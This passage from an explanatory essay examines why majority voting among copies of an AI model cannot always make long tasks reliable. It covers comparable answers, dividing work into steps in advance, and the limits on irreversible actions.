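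Voting also needs answers that the system can compare. In the puzzle, each move has one right answer, so identical answers are easy to count. Three versions of a paragraph or a rough cut will all differ, so another model would have to judge which ones are equivalent. Even then, the majority answer is only what the model usually produces. If a video editor's client wants to keep a pause that the model would normally remove, adding more copies of the model to the vote makes the pause more likely to be removed. Voting is unnecessary where a program can check the result, as with proofs.

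Someone must also be able to divide the work into small steps beforehand. METR intends its tasks to be hard to divide this way. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Meyerson and colleagues have promising early results from having copies of a model vote on how to divide a long multiplication, but they leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide.

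Finally, voting works only if attempts have no consequences until the system chooses one. Copies can vote on the wording of an email before it goes out, but they can't call a customer three times and keep the best call. If the majority pays the wrong supplier or deletes the wrong records, later steps may be unable to fix the mistake. For actions that can't be undone, LeCun's assumption that nobody repairs the error is true. A firm can require a person to approve these actions first, but each approval takes some of the human time that Demirer and colleagues' long AI chains are supposed to save.
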